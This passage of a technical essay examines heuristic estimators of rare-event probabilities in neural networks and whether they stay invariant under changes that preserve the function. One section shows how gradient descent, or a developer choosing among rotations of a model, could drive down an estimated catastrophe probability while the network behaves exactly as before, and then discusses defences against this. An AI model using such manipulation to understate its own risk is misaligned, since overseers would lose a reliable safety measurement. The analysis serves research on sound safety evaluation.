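with the sum over i, j and l. At an activation layer, it uses a longer version of the Hermite series, in which each term multiplies some Hermite coefficients by some cumulants of the inputs, and keeps a fixed finite set of terms. At the output, the estimate is the vector of first-order cumulants.

The rescaling argument also applies to these terms. Each coefficient aₖ(i) contributes a factor of λᵢ¹⁻ᵏ. The accompanying cumulants contain the index i exactly k times, so they contribute λᵢᵏ. The product is λᵢ, as required.

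The analysis covers networks of width n with a fixed number of layers and independent normal weights of variance 2/n. For polynomial activation functions, the mean squared error is provably of order 1/nᴷ. In experiments, the error for ReLU networks follows the same curve at large widths. The number of operations grows as nᴷ⁺¹. From the third order on, storing the tables in factorised form reduces this to nᴷ without changing the output. In wide enough networks, the factorised version reaches a given error with about n times fewer operations than sampling.

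At width 256, the factorised version beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling at K = 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the code did less well against sampling when measured by running time. Another test replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. At K = 3, using as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed under 30 per cent for probabilities of about two in a million. Events that rare are a hundred times too rare to be expected in that many samples.

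These results depend on how the algorithm handles cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. In a wide random network, two different neurons have a covariance of order 1/√n, so the successive powers in the Hermite series shrink quickly. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so cutting off the series leaves an error however wide the network is. For a ReLU with a standard normal input, the first term gives a variance of ½ · ½ · 1 = 0.25, but the correct value is 0.341.

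The algorithm avoids this by expanding powers of the activation function separately. At K = 2, this means computing each variance from the exact Gaussian formula and using the series only for pairs of different neurons. At odd K, the algorithm also tracks one extra number, a sum over cumulants of order K + 1 whose indices come in equal pairs. In an ablation that left out both adjustments, the mean squared error stayed of order 1 instead of falling with width, and the algorithm did worse than sampling.

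So an accurate estimate here requires a rule that refers to individual neurons. Such a rule can still be invariant, because reordering and rescaling never turn one neuron into a mixture of several. In a transformer, the same rule would apply to the hidden units inside each block and would not refer to the coordinates of the residual stream.

### The extra trace term

The extra number is a different matter. At K = 1 it is the trace of the covariance matrix, meaning the total variance of the layer. Wu and colleagues' pseudocode for this case computes each unit's variance after the ReLU, averages these over the layer, and then gives every unit the average. The next layer's unit i receives the variance

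(average variance) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

Take two hidden units with variance 1, both with outgoing weight 1. The average variance is 1 and the squared weights add up to 2, so the next unit gets a variance of 2, as it would from variance-only propagation. Now multiply the incoming weights and bias of one unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The variances become 100 and 1, with an average of 50.5, and the squared weights become 0.01 and 1. The next unit gets

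50.5 × 1.01 = 51.005.

The function hasn't changed, but the estimated variance is more than 25 times larger. If the next unit's input has mean zero, the estimate of its average output after the ReLU rises from 0.56 to 2.85, and the estimated probability that its input exceeds 6 rises from 0.000011 to 0.20. For a general factor c, the estimated variance is (c + 1/c)²/2, which is smallest at c = 1 and has no upper limit.

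This calculation applies the published pseudocode to weights that Wu and colleagues did not test. It doesn't contradict their theorem, which bounds an average over random weights, because a wide random layer almost never contains a unit ten times larger than its neighbours. Wu and colleagues also say that tracking every unit's variance would lower the error, and that they kept only the total to be consistent with their general formulation.

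That formulation is itself motivated by a symmetry. A matrix of independent normal weights is as likely as any rotated version of it, so the paper decomposes each table of cumulants into parts that rotations do not mix, and keeps or drops whole parts. The trace is the part of the covariance matrix that no rotation changes. But the rotational symmetry is a property of the weight distribution, while a single ReLU network drawn from it has rescaling symmetry instead, and rescaling changes the trace.

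The reverse holds for the residual stream (2g, 0), where the invariant estimator is never better than the one that depends on the basis. The K = 1 rule estimates the variance of z as 2 at every angle, because the average variance is 2 and the neuron's squared weights add up to 1 in every basis. The true value is 4. Variance-only propagation gives 4 in the original basis and reaches 2 only in the worst one.

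Larger odd values of K have the same weakness in a higher-order term. At K = 3, the algorithm tracks the means, covariances and third-order cumulants in full and adds one number for the fourth order. Suppose two independent units each have a fourth-order cumulant of 1, so their sum has one of 2. A rotationally symmetric table with the same trace gives the sum a fourth-order cumulant of 3. If we rescale one unit by 10, this method gives about 3,800. For moderate rescalings, the effect on the final estimate should be smaller than at K = 1, because the variances are now correct, but the effect still has no upper limit. For even K, the basic algorithm has no trace term and is invariant under rescaling. An augmented version keeps more of the next order's traces and discards the rest of that order, but rescaling changes which part is discarded.

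### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, Wu and Hilton's method for transformers, runs the model and recombines parts of the recorded activation vectors. Changes inside the layers therefore cannot affect its estimate if they leave those vectors the same. Only a change to the vectors' coordinates could affect it, such as a rotation of the residual stream.

The method records the vector v just before the final matrix that produces a score for every token. From n inputs it computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of v. It then finds a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and replaces each v by

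u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

This step, called whitening, produces vectors u with mean zero and the identity as their covariance matrix, so their components along any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The method then looks for the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the rare token, and takes its direction d. It splits every u into a part a along d and a remainder b, then recombines these parts across vectors. The estimate is the share of recombined vectors that produce the token.

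Many matrices satisfy AAᵀ = Σ. Wu and Hilton compute one by Cholesky decomposition, which returns the one with zeros above the diagonal, so the result depends on the order and direction of the coordinate axes. For example, suppose Σ is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and v − μ = (2, 0). The Cholesky matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the whitened vector is (1, 0). If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the covariance matrix becomes [2.5 1.5; 1.5 2.5] and v − μ becomes (1.414, 1.414). The whitened vector becomes (0.894, 0.447), which still has length 1.

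This holds in general. If A′ is any matrix with A′A′ᵀ = QΣQᵀ, then A′ = QAR for some orthogonal matrix R, and the new whitened vectors are

u′ = (QAR)⁻¹Q(v − μ) = Rᵀu.

Whitening thus removes the dependence on the original basis, except for a rotation or reflection R. The same R acts on all the whitened vectors and on the region of vectors that produce the rare token. Since R preserves lengths, the shortest vector in the old region becomes the shortest vector in the new one. The direction d becomes Rᵀd, the parts a and b become Rᵀa and Rᵀb, and the same combinations produce the token. The count therefore stays the same, apart from small differences due to the randomised search for d.

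The estimate's invariance depends on the choice of d. If the method had split each vector along its first whitened coordinate, the estimate would have depended on the basis, because whitening with a Cholesky matrix only shifts and rescales the first coordinate. Wu and Hilton chose d for efficiency. An event of probability 10⁻⁸ takes about 10⁴ samples if a and b contribute equally, but about 10⁸ if the rare token requires a large value of a alone, because recombination then doesn't help. Wu and Hilton also tried the direction that most increases the token's score and the average direction of a Gaussian restricted to the token's region. Neither is defined by particular coordinates, so either would also have made the estimate invariant.

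In practice the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity, ε·I, to Σ before the decomposition, which keeps A invertible when some direction has almost no variance. A rotation doesn't affect this term, because Q(εI)Qᵀ = εI. Folding the gains of the last normalisation into the final matrix does affect it, because folding divides each coordinate of v by a different number. The estimate would be invariant under folding without ε, but with ε it can change slightly, mainly if the directions with very little variance matter for the token.

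The method is inaccurate despite its invariance, and its errors would be the same in any rotated copy of the models. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. On the one-layer model the average score was 1.70, against 1.37 and 1.55 for two forms of importance sampling and 2.49 for the best constant guess. On the four-layer model it was 2.16, against 1.92, 1.48 and 2.62. Using more samples improved the results, but they levelled off while still worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this plateau to the assumption that a and b are independent, since the error from an unequal split would disappear with enough samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that the method tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

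### Whitened coordinates treated as independent

GA-AMLS, the method proposed in the 2026 follow-up, also whitens the activations, but its next step can bring back the dependence on the basis. It fits a distribution to the whitened vectors, treating their coordinates as independent and giving each one a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. It then draws new vectors from this distribution and approaches the rare event in stages. At each stage it keeps the vectors in which the target token comes closest to having the top score, and it multiplies the fractions kept to estimate the event's probability.

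The leftover rotation R would not change a product of independent standard Gaussians, which is the same in every direction, but it can change a product of Student-t distributions, whose tails are heavier in some directions than in others. With 5 degrees of freedom, for instance, the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) is 6 along each coordinate axis, 3 along the diagonal between two axes, and about 0.01 along a direction spread evenly over 512 axes. The estimated probability of an extreme value in a given direction therefore depends on how that direction is oriented relative to the whitened axes.

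The paper requires only that AAᵀ = Σ, which does not determine the axes. If A were a Cholesky matrix, rotating the stream would change the axes relative to the activations, and the estimate would change too. If the axes instead followed the principal components of the activations, the directions in which the activations vary most, they would rotate with the stream and the estimate would stay the same, provided that no two components had the same variance.

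In the authors' tuning runs, replacing the Student-t distribution with a Gaussian gave a loss 5.12 times higher at the median. This does not by itself show that using particular axes helps, because the Student-t version has heavier tails as well as preferred axes. Testing a version with equally heavy tails in every direction would separate the two effects. The authors attribute some of their worst underestimates to tails that the product distribution fits badly, and they acknowledge that it can miss dependence between coordinates.

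### Sampling as the invariant baseline

Plain sampling uses only the network's outputs, so with the same random inputs it returns the same estimate for any two networks that compute the same function, apart from rounding. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods are also invariant under these symmetries, because they use only the model's scores and the gradients of those scores with respect to the input tokens.

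When a weight change alters the function but preserves its average, a sampling estimate can change while propagation estimates stay the same. For example, the rotation of standard normal inputs from the previous section replaces the first layer's weights W₁ with W₁Q. Variance-only, covariance and cumulant propagation each give exactly the same estimate as before, because they depend on W₁ only through W₁W₁ᵀ or its diagonal, which the rotation leaves unchanged. Sampling with the same inputs gives a slightly different estimate, within its usual error.

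The table shows whether each estimate stays the same. The entries for rotation are for a residual stream with folded gains. They use the natural extension of the propagation algorithms to that stream, because Wu and colleagues define theirs for networks without residual connections.

| Estimator | Reordering hidden units | Rescaling ReLU units | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, with the same inputs | same | same | same |
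| Variance-only propagation | same | same | changes |
| Covariance propagation with a list of pairs | same, if the list follows the units | same | changes |
| Full covariance propagation, exact or truncated | same | same | same |
| Cumulant propagation, basic version, K even | same | same | same |
| Cumulant propagation, K odd | same | changes | same |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | same | same | same |
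| GA-AMLS | same | same | depends on the choice of A |

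## Why might a sound estimator have to be invariant?

Variance-only propagation can give the same neuron a variance of 4 in one basis and 2 in another. Whether this counts against the method depends on what we can reasonably expect of a best guess. One might object that the two estimates contradict each other, that a good estimator must take into account a proof that the variance is the same in both bases, or that a developer could exploit the difference.

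### One quantity, two values

Two settings of the weights in the same orbit compute the same function, so they have the same average output. If an estimator returns 0.80 for one and 0.56 for the other, we know that at least one estimate is wrong without running either network.

The problem also arises in logical circuits. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit with three random input bits that outputs 1 only for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability of a 1 is 2/8. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, we get an estimate of 30/64, or about 0.47, which is too high because the last gate compares two intermediate values that share an input. But we can also build the same function as "the first and third bits differ, and the second is 0". The same rule then gives ½ · ½ = 0.25, the true probability.

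Researchers have demanded invariance for other quantities computed from a network's weights. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) studies a method that measures a network's uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian around its trained weights. How strongly the method favours small weights depends on a number called the prior precision, which it chooses by maximising an approximate probability of the training data. Pal and Rai argue that if a quantity changes when the weights are transformed in a way that preserves the function, it is a property of the particular weights and not of what the network has learned.

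Pal and Rai's simplest example is the network f(x) = c ReLU(ax). Multiplying a by α and dividing c by α preserves the function, but the chosen precision depends on (αa)² + (c/α)². Suppose a, c, the noise variance and the sum of the squared training inputs are all 1. The precision is then 0.41 for α = 1 and 0.01 for α = 10. The method's variance for the output at x = 1 rises from 0.83 to 1.00, although the output is the same. They also cite a 2017 result by Dinh and colleagues that rescaling can arbitrarily change the curvature of the training loss around a network.

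Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, make the same demand of a measure of complexity, because they want two models that are essentially the same to be equally complex. They consider the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If this volume is proportional to ε^λ for small ε, the coefficient is λ. For the loss w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Measuring w₁ in units ten times smaller makes the area 10πε, but λ is still 1. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables near the minimum alters λ.

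These demands apply only partly to heuristic estimators. Lau and colleagues are defining complexity, and a definition that assigned two complexities to one function would not describe the function. The average output is already defined and is the same everywhere on an orbit. Only the estimate of it varies, and an estimate can be reasonable even when it is wrong.

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues allow for this. They want an estimator to return 2 for the constant 2, but it need not return 4 for the expression 2 · 2 if no argument has yet carried out the multiplication. They compare estimates to subjective probabilities. Suppose a coin's bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and someone has flipped the coin. An observer can reasonably give heads a probability of 0.5 without knowing the bias, p after learning that the bias is p, and 0 or 1 after seeing the coin land. Similarly,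 a reasoner with limited time might give different guesses for two descriptions of the same quantity before recognising that they are equal.

This seems right for equalities that are hard to discover. It is less convincing for the rotation of a residual stream, because the proof takes a few lines and the programmer can know it before writing the estimator. The three observers of the coin also have different information, whereas the estimator receives a complete set of weights in either basis. To defend its two different estimates, we have to argue that it left some relevant computation undone, or that one basis contains useful information that the other lacks.

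Even if we accept that the two answers should agree, we still need to decide what to do with them. Christiano and colleagues faced a similar problem with graphs, which are sets of points joined by weighted arrows. They wanted to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every point exactly once, where a trip's weight is the product of its arrows' weights. One estimate uses the average weight of the arrows leaving each point, and another uses the average weight of the arrows arriving. The two estimates can have opposite signs.

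For example, take three points with the weights

A→B = 3, B→C = 1, C→A = 2, A→C = −2, C→B = 1, B→A = 1.

The two possible round trips have weights 3 · 1 · 2 = 6 and −2 · 1 · 1 = −2, so the true total is 4. The average outgoing weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which gives an estimate of 2 · 0.5 · 1 · 1.5 = 1.5. The average incoming weights are 1.5, 2 and −0.5, which gives −3. Reversing every arrow swaps the two estimates but leaves the total at 4, so an estimator that used only outgoing arrows would change from 1.5 to −3 even though the true total had not changed.

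Christiano and colleagues combine the two estimates. When all weights are positive, they essentially multiply the two and divide by a cruder estimate based on the average weight of all arrows. The result treats incoming and outgoing arrows alike, so reversing the arrows no longer changes it. It was more accurate than either original estimate for many kinds of random graphs. But removing the inconsistency did not by itself make the estimate reliable. When a few weights were far larger than the rest, it did much worse than even the crude estimate, until the researchers corrected for a correlation they had missed.

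### Respect for proofs

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have for any set of arguments:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
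- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change the estimate.
- By default, the estimator uses the presumption of independence.

The fifth property is a kind of invariance, but it concerns the arguments rather than the weights. Although none of the six properties refers to a network's symmetries, the second and third together imply a limited form of invariance.

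Let X be the average output for the weights θ, and let Y be the average output for the transformed weights g·θ. A proof that g preserves the function also proves that X − Y ≥ 0 and that Y − X ≥ 0. By the third property, there are heuristic arguments corresponding to these two proofs. Write Ê for the estimate once the estimator has both arguments. Then

Ê(X − Y) ≥ 0 and Ê(Y − X) ≥ 0.

By linearity, Ê(X − Y) ≥ 0 and Ê(Y − X) ≥ 0 imply Ê(X) ≥ Ê(Y) and Ê(Y) ≥ Ê(X), so the two estimates are equal. Christiano and colleagues state this consequence for any two provably equal quantities, which include the same quantity computed before and after a symmetry is applied to the weights.

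The estimates have to agree only once the estimator has the proof. Before that, it can return 0.80 for one network and 0.56 for the other without violating any of the six properties. Once it has the proof, the estimator can't treat that proof as irrelevant to both quantities, because neither estimate would change and they would still disagree.

The proof also does not determine the common value. The estimator could return 0.80 for both networks, or 0.56, or the midpoint, 0.68. In the two-coordinate example, tracking the covariance between the two stream coordinates does determine the value, because the estimator then gives the correct variance in both bases, even without being given the symmetry.

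One might still ask why an estimator should wait for a proof that everyone already knows. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues suggests a principle that bears on this, namely that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They propose a condition called iterated estimation. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. Then

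G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Under this condition, the estimator's current estimate should equal its prediction of what it would estimate given more arguments. Suppose it estimates the variance at 2 but can predict that the symmetry proof would raise this estimate to 3. Then its estimate should already be 3.

This gives some support to building known symmetries into an estimator from the start, but it isn't decisive. The reasoner must be able to foresee the revised estimate, which the symmetry proof alone does not determine. Nothing in a rotated network identifies the rotation that produced it, either. The estimates for its rotated copies range between 2 and 4, and the condition gives no reason to prefer any of them. Christiano and colleagues themselves point out that an estimator could satisfy the condition trivially by treating expressions about its own output as a special case.

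A larger difficulty is that the argument for invariance applies to an estimator that may not exist. Christiano and colleagues knew of none that had all six properties. In their general version of cumulant propagation, the arguments list which cumulants to track. This version satisfies every property except respect for proofs, the one that the case for invariance depends on.

They show how it fails with three variables X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but the estimator doesn't track the covariance of X and Z and so sets it to zero. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

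1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero would fix the sign, but a simple version of this fix violates linearity. A better approach is to fill in the missing covariance with 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, the value that assumes the least beyond what is known, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For cumulants of higher order, however, Christiano and colleagues did not know a comparable repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

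An estimator can also be invariant without respecting proofs. One that tracks every cumulant up to the fourth order and sets the rest to zero treats all rotated bases alike. But for a variable with mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0 and fourth cumulant 100, it estimates the average of (100X − X³)² as roughly −9,000, even though the average of a square cannot be negative. If no efficient estimator can have all six properties, researchers may have to weaken respect for proofs, which would also weaken the argument for invariance that relies on it.

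### Lowering the estimate without changing the behaviour

The case for invariance is more practical when developers train on the estimates. Wu and colleagues point out that their estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can lower them. They demonstrated this by training a small network to imitate a random network of a different width, using estimates in place of samples. They suggest that training on such estimates could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophic rare events. So it matters whether training can lower the estimate without lowering the probability.

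The following argument does not come from a paper, but the two-coordinate example is enough to work it out. Let the residual stream be (u₁g, u₂g) for a standard normal g, and let the neuron have weights r₁ and r₂. Its input is

z = (r₁u₁ + r₂u₂)g.

If a₁ = r₁u₁ and a₂ = r₂u₂, the true variance of z is (a₁ + a₂)², but variance-only propagation gives a₁² + a₂². The estimate therefore depends on how the sum a₁ + a₂ is divided between the two products, even though the function does not. Rotating the original basis by θ changes the products from 2 and 0 to 2cos²θ and 2sin²θ, which gives the earlier estimate of 3 + cos 4θ.

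Suppose the training loss penalizes the estimated probability that z exceeds 6, and its other terms depend only on what the network computes, so they are constant along the orbit. The estimated variance changes with θ at the rate −4 sin 4θ, which is negative between 0 and 45 degrees, so gradient descent increases θ throughout this range. The slope is zero at exactly 0 degrees, but any small disturbance will start the drift.

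| Rotation | Estimated variance | Estimated probability that z > 6 | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
| 10° | 3.77 | 0.00099 | 0.00135 |
| 22.5° | 3 | 0.00027 | 0.00135 |
| 45° | 2 | 0.000011 | 0.00135 |

The estimated probability falls about 120-fold, while the neuron behaves exactly as before. Two products that add up to 2 have the smallest sum of squares when both are 1, so with two coordinates the estimate can't fall any further. With d coordinates the minimum variance is 4/d. In a stream of width 512, the threshold would then be 68 estimated standard deviations above the mean. The estimated probability would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰³, although the event would still happen about once in 740 inputs.

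Training could also make the event actually rarer, by reducing a₁ + a₂. But this changes the neuron's input and might make the network worse at its task, whereas the rotation leaves its performance unchanged. In a real network, however, many neurons read from the same stream, and a rotation that lowers the estimate for one can raise it for others. The example shows that the loss allows such a drift, but how far a real training run would drift depends on those other neurons and on the optimiser.

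Rescaling offers a similar opportunity if the estimator uses the K = 1 rule of Wu and colleagues, which gives every unit in a layer the average variance. Take two hidden units with variance 1, and let the next unit read only the first of them, with weight 1. The estimated variance of the next unit is 1. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weight by c, the estimate becomes

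½(c² + 1) · 1/c² = ½(1 + 1/c²).

For c = 10 this is 0.505, and it falls towards 0.5 as c grows. With n hidden units the limit is 1/n. Since the estimate never reaches its limit, gradient descent could keep lowering it by increasing c indefinitely.

The gradient of an invariant estimate has no component along the orbit, so training can't lower the estimate by moving in that direction.

The same weakness can matter after training. A developer who has to report an estimate could try many rotations of the finished model and submit the one with the lowest estimated risk. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the choice of arguments. Suppose we are estimating a sum of many values, each +1 or −1, and each argument reveals one value. Someone who reveals only negative values can make the estimate very low even if the true sum is positive. Letting an opponent choose arguments for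 the other side does not always solve this, because arguments of equal length may move the estimate further in one direction than in the other. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate would also have to account for how someone selected the arguments. The same applies to the choice of basis, because an estimated variance of 2 is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer chose the basis to minimise it.

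An invariant estimator is not the only protection, however. During training, the developer could remove the part of each gradient that points along the orbit. In the example, a small rotation moves the four weights (u₁, u₂, r₁, r₂) in the direction

t = (−u₂, u₁, −r₂, r₁).

Replacing the gradient G with G − (G·t / t·t)t removes its component along t. An optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately could bring this component back, so applying the correction to the optimiser's final step is safer. This would stop the drift to first order, but the estimator would still depend on the basis, so a developer could change the estimate by rotating the model after training.

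We could also convert every network to an agreed basis before estimating anything, for example by rotating the stream so that its first coordinate follows the direction in which the activations vary most. Every rotated copy in the two-coordinate example then returns to (2g, 0), up to sign, and variance-only propagation gives 4 for all of them. Pal and Rai use the same idea for rescaling. Before fitting their Gaussian, they adjust each hidden unit to a fixed balance between its incoming and outgoing weights, set by a parameter γ between 0 and 1. For any fixed γ the result is the same along the whole orbit, but different values of γ can give different results, so they use the approximate probability of the training data to choose γ.

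This second option blocks exploitation because it makes the whole procedure invariant. Variance-only propagation still depends on the basis, but doing the conversion first removes that dependence from the final estimate. The exploitation argument is therefore compatible with using a particular basis inside the calculation, as long as nobody can change the final estimate by moving the network along its orbit.

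Even an invariant method such as covariance propagation allows some free reductions. In the small network that computes ReLU(x), for example, changing the final unit's weight on ReLU(−x) from 0 back to −1 lowers the estimate from 0.485 to 0.399. The lower estimate is correct here, but in another network the same kind of change could push the estimate below the true value.

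## Can an estimator be invariant under every change that preserves the function?

Covariance propagation is invariant under reordering, rescaling and rotation, yet it returns 0.485 and 0.399 for two networks that both compute ReLU(x). If two networks should get the same estimate because they have the same average output, this pair seemingly should too. Applying that reasoning to every pair of networks that compute the same function requires an estimator that depends only on the function.

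### The absorption law

Such pairs arise easily in logical circuits. By the absorption law, "x and (x or y)" always has the same truth value as x, so if x and y are independent random bits, its true probability is 1/2. The simplest rule that Christiano and colleagues give for circuits treats the inputs to every gate as independent. It assigns "x or y" the probability 3/4, since this is false only when both bits are 0, and then multiplies 1/2 by 3/4 to get 3/8 for the whole expression.

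Repeating the rewrite makes the error worse. The formula "x and (x or y₁) and … and (x or yₖ)" still equals x, but its estimate is ½ · (¾)ᵏ, or 0.028 for k = 10. Rewriting x as "x or (x and y)", which also equals x, raises the estimate instead, to 5/8 after one use and 0.97 after ten.

Tracking the covariance between x and "x or y" would correct the first estimate. An estimator could also simplify the circuit with the absorption law, wherever the law applies, before estimating. But this handles only one law, and there are many other ways to write the same function. A complete simplifier would reduce all circuits for the same function to one form, so it would have to recognise every circuit that always outputs 0. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient program can do this.

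### From formulas to networks

The following argument combines standard results from complexity theory. It begins with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a logical formula true. We can take the formula to be a list of clauses that must all hold, such as

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z).

Satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and an efficient method for satisfiability would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. A method is efficient if its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input's size.

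A small ReLU network can evaluate such a formula. Give it one input per variable and one hidden unit per clause, and let each hidden unit compute

v = ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's terms),

where x counts as x and "not x" counts as 1 − x. For the clause (x or y or not z) this is ReLU(z − x − y). It equals 1 for x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, the only combination that violates the clause, and 0 for all others. The output unit computes ReLU(1 − the sum of all v), which is 1 if no clause fails and 0 otherwise.

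If the formula has no solution, this network computes the zero function. If it has exactly one solution, the network outputs 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. With 100 variables, the average output is 0 in the first case and 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, in the second.

Now suppose that an estimator is efficient and depends only on the function. Suppose also that it gives the zero function a different value from every function that is 1 at a single input. Then we can decide whether a formula with at most one solution has one:

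1. Build the network for the formula.
2. Run the estimator on it, and also on a network with the same inputs whose weights are all zero.
3. If the two estimates agree, the formula has no solution. If they differ, it has one.

If there is no solution, both networks compute the zero function, so their estimates must agree. Otherwise the estimates must differ, though they don't need to be accurate.

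Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that formulas with at most one solution are essentially as hard to solve as formulas in general. Their method adds random constraints to a formula, each of which requires a random set of variables to contain, say, an even number of 1s. Each constraint removes about half the solutions, so ten constraints cut a thousand solutions down to about one. We don't know in advance how many constraints to add, but trying every number and repeating the process will isolate a single solution often enough. The constraints can't create a solution where there was none, so the method never reports one wrongly.

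The estimator would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm that errs in only one direction for every problem in NP. RP is the class of problems with such algorithms. No estimator has all the assumed properties unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

The argument also works for normally distributed inputs. The network first computes bᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − 1), which clips each input to between 0 and 1. Let tᵢ be the distance from bᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output becomes ReLU(1 − Σv − Σt). If the formula has no solution, rounding every bᵢ to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. That clause's v is then at least 1 − Σt at the unrounded point, so the output is zero everywhere. If the formula has a solution, the output is positive in a region with positive probability, and the estimator would have to distinguish this function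 from the zero function.

### What this means for rare events

Every existing method lacks one of the three properties. Running the network on all 2ⁿ inputs is exact but takes too long. Returning 90 for every network is efficient and invariant but doesn't distinguish between networks. Variance-only and covariance propagation are not fully invariant, and neither is the rule for circuits, which assigns "x and not x" a probability of 1/4 although it is never true.

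Sampling with a fixed set of inputs is efficient, and the estimate depends only on the function. Christiano and colleagues observe that it would stay the same even if someone cryptographically scrambled the circuit. But the estimate is 0 for the zero function and for nearly every function that is 1 at only one input. With 100 input bits and a billion samples, the chance of hitting that input is less than 10⁻²¹.

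The conflict is therefore confined to events too rare to show up in samples. For an event with probability 1 in 1,000, sampling is efficient, accurate and invariant. Heuristic estimators are meant for much rarer events. Christiano and colleagues hope to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², which would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples if done by sampling. They claim only that this is possible for many circuits. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out an estimator that works for every network that training is likely to produce.

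However, someone could build hard cases on purpose. They could take a one-way permutation g, a function that rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse, then choose a secret string s and publish y = g(s). They could then build a circuit that outputs 1 on input z exactly when g(z) = y and the first bit of z is 1. Only s satisfies g(z) = y, so the circuit outputs 1 at a single input if s begins with 1, and 0 everywhere if s begins with 0. An estimator with all three properties would reveal this bit, and n such circuits, one for each bit, would reveal all of s.

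Christiano and colleagues use a related construction to argue that nobody could efficiently prove that a suitably scrambled circuit always outputs 1, because nobody could detect a change to its output on one well-chosen input. The weaker requirement that an estimator respect proofs avoids this difficulty because it applies only after someone has proved the two networks equivalent.

### Representation independence in probabilistic inference

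A similar conflict arises when information is incomplete, even with unlimited computing power. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, study procedures that draw conclusions from partial information about probabilities, such as maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the information. If we know nothing about an object and the only proposition is "colourful", maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If we instead have separate propositions for red, blue and green, and define "colourful" as "red or blue or green", the probability becomes 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations contains no colour.

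In their framework, a procedure takes a knowledge base, which is a set of constraints on probabilities. It selects some of the distributions that satisfy the constraints and concludes whatever is true in all the selected ones. Logical entailment draws the fewest conclusions, because it selects every distribution that satisfies the constraints. A change of representation is a map f from the events of one space to the events of another that respects "or" and "not". It is faithful if S implies T exactly when f(S) implies f(T), which means that it adds no logical information. A procedure is representation independent if it draws corresponding conclusions before and after every faithful change.

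The theorem closest to heuristic estimation concerns a weak version of the presumption of independence. A procedure enforces minimal default independence if, whenever the knowledge base constrains only a space X, the procedure infers that Pr(S and T) = Pr(S) · Pr(T) for every event S in X and every event T in another space Y. Halpern and Koller prove that no such procedure is representation independent if it accepts every constraint of the form α ≤ Pr(S) ≤ β. They also assume throughout that the procedure works on finite spaces of every size and on the product of any two of its spaces.

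We can see the clash in a small case. Suppose we know only that Pr(S) = 1/3, and write t for the probability of an unrelated event T. Let T′ be the event that S and T are both true or both false. We can describe the same four possibilities with S and T or with S and T′, so a representation-independent procedure must treat S as independent of both. But "S and T′" is the same event as "S and T", so T′ must also have probability t. Adding up its two cases gives

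t = t/3 + (2/3)(1 − t),

and hence t = 1/2. By the same reasoning, if Y has three mutually exclusive outcomes, each of them must have probability 1/2, which is impossible.

Another of their theorems covers knowledge bases that state only that some event T is certain. If T neither implies S nor rules it out, a representation-independent procedure can conclude at most that Pr(S) lies strictly between 0 and 1. This limit does not hold for every knowledge base, since they also construct a representation-independent procedure that infers Pr(S) ≥ 1/3 from Pr(S) ≥ 1/4.

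Neither theorem applies directly to neural networks. A heuristic estimator receives all the weights, which logically determine the exact average output, so an estimator restricted to entailment would have to compute that average exactly. The estimator is limited by computation, whereas Halpern and Koller's procedures are limited by missing information. In both settings, though, treating quantities as independent by default requires choosing which quantities, and a change of description can change that choice.

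Halpern and Koller take their results as support for the view that a choice of representation carries information, but they also see a limit to this view. If two agents have different sensors but have not yet observed anything, it would be odd for them to disagree about the distance to a tree, and odder still for them to swap opinions when they swap sensors.

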